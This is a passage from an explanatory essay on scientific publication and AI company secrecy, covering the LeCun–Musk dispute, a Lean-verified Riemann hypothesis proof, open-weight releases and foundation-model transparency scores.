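Karikó's case is a good argument against judging scientists by whether prestigious journals accept their papers, but not against publishing. The less famous journal *Immunity* published the paper later in 2005, and other researchers, including a founder of the vaccine maker Moderna, could then build on it.

LeCun could also fairly reply to both critics that a list of recent papers was a sensible answer to Musk, who had asked what science he had done in the past five years and implied that he had done none. Anyone who doubted the papers' quality could follow the link and read them. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that luck may play a large part in the acceptance of a single paper, but it is a less plausible explanation for dozens.

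The number of papers is much weaker evidence of what LeCun did himself. Eighty papers in 29 months is nearly three a month, and one reader of Marcus's newsletter joked that anybody who claims such a rate "wrote zero papers" and runs a laboratory. The head of a research group may have supplied the central idea, supervised a student every week, found the money, or commented on a late draft, and the author list usually looks the same in each case. A long publication record does show that the group is active and that its senior member is willing to answer for the results. Readers need a statement of contributions or the co-authors' testimony to learn who did what. The problem is more extreme for Musk's single paper, which lists "Neuralink" as second author.

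### A proof that did not wait for a journal

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

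After a computer check of this kind, people still have to confirm that the statement at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an assumption. But they do not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or a referee on the steps in between.

Anthropic could have run the same check in private and been just as sure of the result, so LeCun's worry about self-deception has little force where such a checker exists. But everyone else needed Anthropic to release the file before they could confirm the result, so publication in the broad sense still mattered.

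Peer review would answer other questions, such as which ideas in the proof are new, why they work, and whether a mathematician can learn anything from them. Nobody is going to read the proof's 17 million lines to find out. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, which would be less impractical to review. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed that version by computer too, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

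To reproduce the discovery, outsiders would need the same model, the instructions Alpöge gave it and a record of the failed attempts, and a second run might proceed differently or fail. This does not affect whether the theorem is true, because a proof's correctness does not depend on how it was found. But it does matter for any claim about how much of the work Claude can do without a mathematician like Alpöge to guide it, which is an experimental claim that Lean cannot check.

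## Should companies publish their AI research?

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives the model's test results but leaves out its size, architecture, and training method. Most of the leading AI companies now do something similar, publishing some of their research and keeping back the parts that would help a rival most.

### LeCun's reasons for openness

LeCun made his fullest case for publishing in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. He points out that an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and that the person who has it may be a student without the computers to test it properly. If the student publishes, someone with more money can take the idea further.

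The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, grew out of published work. LeCun credits Yoshua Bengio's university laboratory with getting people interested, around 2015, in "attention", a way for a network to give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Google researchers built the transformer around this existing idea and published the design in 2017. OpenAI then used the design for its GPT models without having to invent it.

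LeCun's other arguments appeal to a company's self-interest. He says a company will struggle to hire a "self-respecting scientist" if it forbids them to discuss their work. A product may be twenty years away, so researchers need papers and citations to show for their efforts in the meantime. Managers need them too, because they find it very hard to judge which research will matter. LeCun says that if a preprint from a company's own laboratory collects 200 citations in a few months, the company should probably pay attention to it.

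He also told Manyika that secrecy slows a company down, and that a handful of people working in secret will never build human-level AI. He added that if you can solve a problem in secret, it "probably was not that difficult to begin with". This claim is almost impossible to refute, because any problem solved in secret can then be called easy. The Riemann hypothesis is still an awkward case for him, because Alpöge and Claude proved it inside one company, though they had more than 160 years of published mathematics to draw on.

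LeCun's position on publishing is more moderate than his slogans. He places research on a spectrum from basic science to engineering and says publication is most useful at the basic end. Work close to a product depends on details of a company's own systems, and he accepts that the company may keep these details secret to protect its competitive edge. He also accepts that people could hold back more for safety or geopolitical reasons, as long as they understand that this will slow progress.

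### What Meta stood to gain

LeCun worked for Meta when he argued with Musk, and Marcus said he should mark LeCun down a bit for that. Meta had commercial reasons to favour openness, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out in an open letter in July 2024. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to AI models, so it lost little by giving them away. It also didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and it hoped outside developers would improve Llama, its family of models.

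A commercial motive helps predict when a company will stop acting on the arguments for openness, though it does not make those arguments false. In July 2025, as Meta spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

### Companies' reasons for secrecy

OpenAI began with promises that LeCun would have approved of. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. It cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that its earlier openness had been a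 mistake. He said competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

Companies have a competitive reason to withhold research. A company that trains a large model pays for many failed experiments, and a rival who reads a full account of what worked can skip them. Since January 2026, California has required developers to post summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, but xAI challenged the law in federal court on trade-secret and free-speech grounds.

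A researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the *Financial Times* in 2025, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google's transformer paper certainly helped OpenAI, but Google had itself taken the idea of attention from published university work.

A company does best when everyone else publishes and it does not. LeCun may be right that secrecy slows the whole field, but that doesn't give any single company a reason to publish. To persuade a board of directors, he has to show that secrecy hurts the company that practises it, so his argument depends heavily on his claim about hiring.

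AI secrets also don't last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain the training in detail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. That lead may have been worth a lot to OpenAI, which sells access to its models. But DeepSeek had spent time and money to discover something OpenAI already knew, much as Coulomb had with Cavendish's law.

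LeCun saw DeepSeek's success as a victory for openness. "Open-source models are surpassing proprietary ones," he wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in Kobie's *Who is Yann LeCun?* That has not held at the top of the field, where Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems were also the least transparent.

The safety argument is older than GPT-4. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full version nine months later, after it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. More recent critics have focused on open weights, the downloadable parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards, and the company cannot take them back. In 2023 Meta tried to get leaked copies of the first Llama taken down, then made the weights of Llama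 2 openly downloadable a few months later.

A paper about a training method is usually less dangerous than a set of weights, because the reader still needs data and very expensive hardware to use the method. But people could use a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards the day it is published, so it makes sense to delay that paper until the company has fixed the weakness. Safety is a much weaker reason for hiding a model's size.

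### Does secrecy put researchers off?

OpenAI and Anthropic are difficult cases for LeCun's claim about hiring. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* names both among the developers that no longer disclose details such as training code and parameter counts for some of their largest systems. Yet in August 2026, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* described Google DeepMind as losing ground to these two companies in particular. High pay, huge computing budgets and the chance to work on the best models evidently make up for a lot of secrecy. Both companies also still publish some research.

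DeepMind made publishing harder in 2025 and was struggling to keep top researchers by the following summer. LeCun would expect this, but Fortune described other reasons researchers were unhappy, including delayed models and a public fight with staff over defence contracts.

All 11 people who founded xAI with Musk have left, according to Gizmodo's *Yann LeCun Calls xAI a Failure, Reignites Feud With Elon Musk*. LeCun told CNBC in 2026 that Musk now found it "very, very difficult" to hire the best people. The Next Web reported that LeCun blamed this on how Musk had treated the previous team. In June 2024, LeCun had complained about both secrecy and Musk's treatment of scientists, and xAI's troubles are better evidence for the complaint about treatment.

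Publishing does not guarantee that researchers will stay, either. Smith (2025) noted in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that more than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication. Rivals can use a good paper to identify people to hire, although nobody has shown that this is why the Llama researchers left.

### Musk's company of engineers

Musk came closest to answering LeCun in July 2025, after an xAI employee advertised for "researchers and engineers". Musk announced that xAI was dropping the distinction that day, which he called a disguised way of ranking one group of engineers above another. "Researcher is a relic term from academia," he wrote, as quoted by NDTV. He said that SpaceX did more meaningful, cutting-edge "research" on rockets and satellites than all the university laboratories on Earth combined, without using that "pretentious,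 low-accountability term".

Musk did not say how he had measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But SpaceX is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can know whether unpublished work is correct. A rocket that lands and flies again has passed a severe public test, and its engineers did not need peer review to know that it worked. However, other engineers cannot learn how to build the rocket by watching it land, and they have to work out most of that themselves.

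LeCun replied on LinkedIn that research and engineering differ in their working practices, methods and openness, and that employers should evaluate them differently. Researchers look for new principles over many years, while engineers build things that have to work soon. He wrote that a company that judges both by the same criteria runs "the risk of killing breakthrough innovation", according to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, which quoted the post.

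LeCun cited Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as examples of what separate research laboratories can do. They support his point about breakthroughs, but Xerox PARC also shows why companies worry that others will profit from their research. Its researchers developed much of the modern graphical computer interface, and Apple and Microsoft made far more money from it than Xerox did. Xerox did earn a great deal from the laser printer, another PARC invention.

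The job title matters less than either man suggested. The Hans India pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic call all their technical employees "members of technical staff". Bell Labs used the same title for its scientists, including LeCun when he worked there. LeCun's point about evaluation is more serious, because if xAI judges everyone by the next release of Grok, few people will spend five years on an idea that might fail.

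Musk did not mention publication in these posts, but he had objected to secrecy at OpenAI, which he helped found. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, three months before his quarrel with LeCun. In his complaint, he noted that no scientific publication described GPT-4's design.

### Stricter reviews at DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The laboratory now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

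A six-month delay is modest, since it would protect a product launch and still let other people build on the work later. By von Hippel's standard, it would hardly count as secrecy. More worryingly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the same scientists said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Bright and Heesen object to this kind of selective publication by drug companies.

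AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific work, shows the change. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released its code in 2021, but in May 2024, the month of LeCun's dispute with Musk, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. Hundreds of scientists protested that they could not check or use it properly, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later. The paper had passed peer review, so it was published in the narrow sense, but for those six months others could not easily reproduce it. By July 2026 Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, which cites another *Financial Times* article.

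Meta also tightened its publication rules in the autumn of 2025. The Information reported that FAIR's papers now needed an additional review before publication, and that Meta wanted the laboratory to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. LeCun was upset enough to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist.

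heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, since an extra review can discourage or delay papers without stopping any. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says that LeCun was reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group as well as to the rules. Former employees had already told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta put commercial teams first. By November LeCun was telling colleagues that he planned to leave.

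### Open weights without the method

Companies often describe a model as open because anyone can download its weights. Other people can then run the model, adapt it to new tasks and test how it behaves, but they cannot learn from the weights how the company made it. Four releases show how much companies differ in what they publish.

| Release | Weights | Training method | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
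| Llama (Meta, February 2023) | For approved researchers | Described in a paper | Paper lists the sources |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Grok-1 (xAI, March 2024) | Downloadable | Barely described | Withheld |
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Downloadable | No technical report | Broad categories only |

Between the first Llama and Llama 4, Meta made its model weights easier to get but disclosed less about how it trained the models. By LeCun's standard, the first release was better science, even though fewer people could download it.

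Outsiders need to know what data a model was trained on to check its results for the kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found, and downloading the weights doesn't give them that information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

xAI has released weights more than once. It followed Grok-1 with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, under a licence that forbids people to use it for training other models. LeCun had praised Musk's position on open source in 2024, and these releases give outsiders something real to work with. They are still much less than the detailed description LeCun had demanded in his long post.

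### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no items, including its data sources and energy use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

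Part of the fall comes from a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its items and made several of them harder to satisfy. Comparing companies' rankings within each year avoids this problem. Among the six companies that the index has covered in all three years, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Meta's score had dropped from 60 to 31 in a year, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists the missing Llama 4 report among the changes that led to such falls.

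The index measures more than LeCun was asking for, since a company can publish an excellent paper and still lose points for not disclosing information about its customers or electricity use. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it publishes unusually detailed papers and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed one on its reasoning model in September 2025. The items on the model itself, which cover basic facts such as its size and architecture, are closer to his standard. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero on these.

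Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 80 of that year's 95 notable models were released without their training code. Only four had open-source training code.

It is harder to say whether companies publish fewer papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements in almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data. These figures are lower bounds, because employees do not always acknowledge their own employer. Companies may also have moved their work to preprints and their own websites, which would still count as publication in LeCun's broad sense.

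Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. While AI researchers are publishing far more, the companies with the most capable models are explaining less about how they built them.

### LeCun's own company

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that works on "world models", AI systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, including the results of their own actions. In March 2026, the company promised to publish its research. It has a stronger incentive to break that promise than Meta had, because it has no advertising business to pay for models that it gives away.

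Under LeCun's spectrum, AMI Labs could keep its product details secret but not its main ideas, because he told Manyika that human-level AI is still "a scientific question" and that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas about it. Papers he writes with his students at New York University will be weak evidence that AMI Labs is keeping its promise to publish, since universities publish anyway. A better test will be whether the company publishes a training method that works and that a larger rival could copy within weeks.
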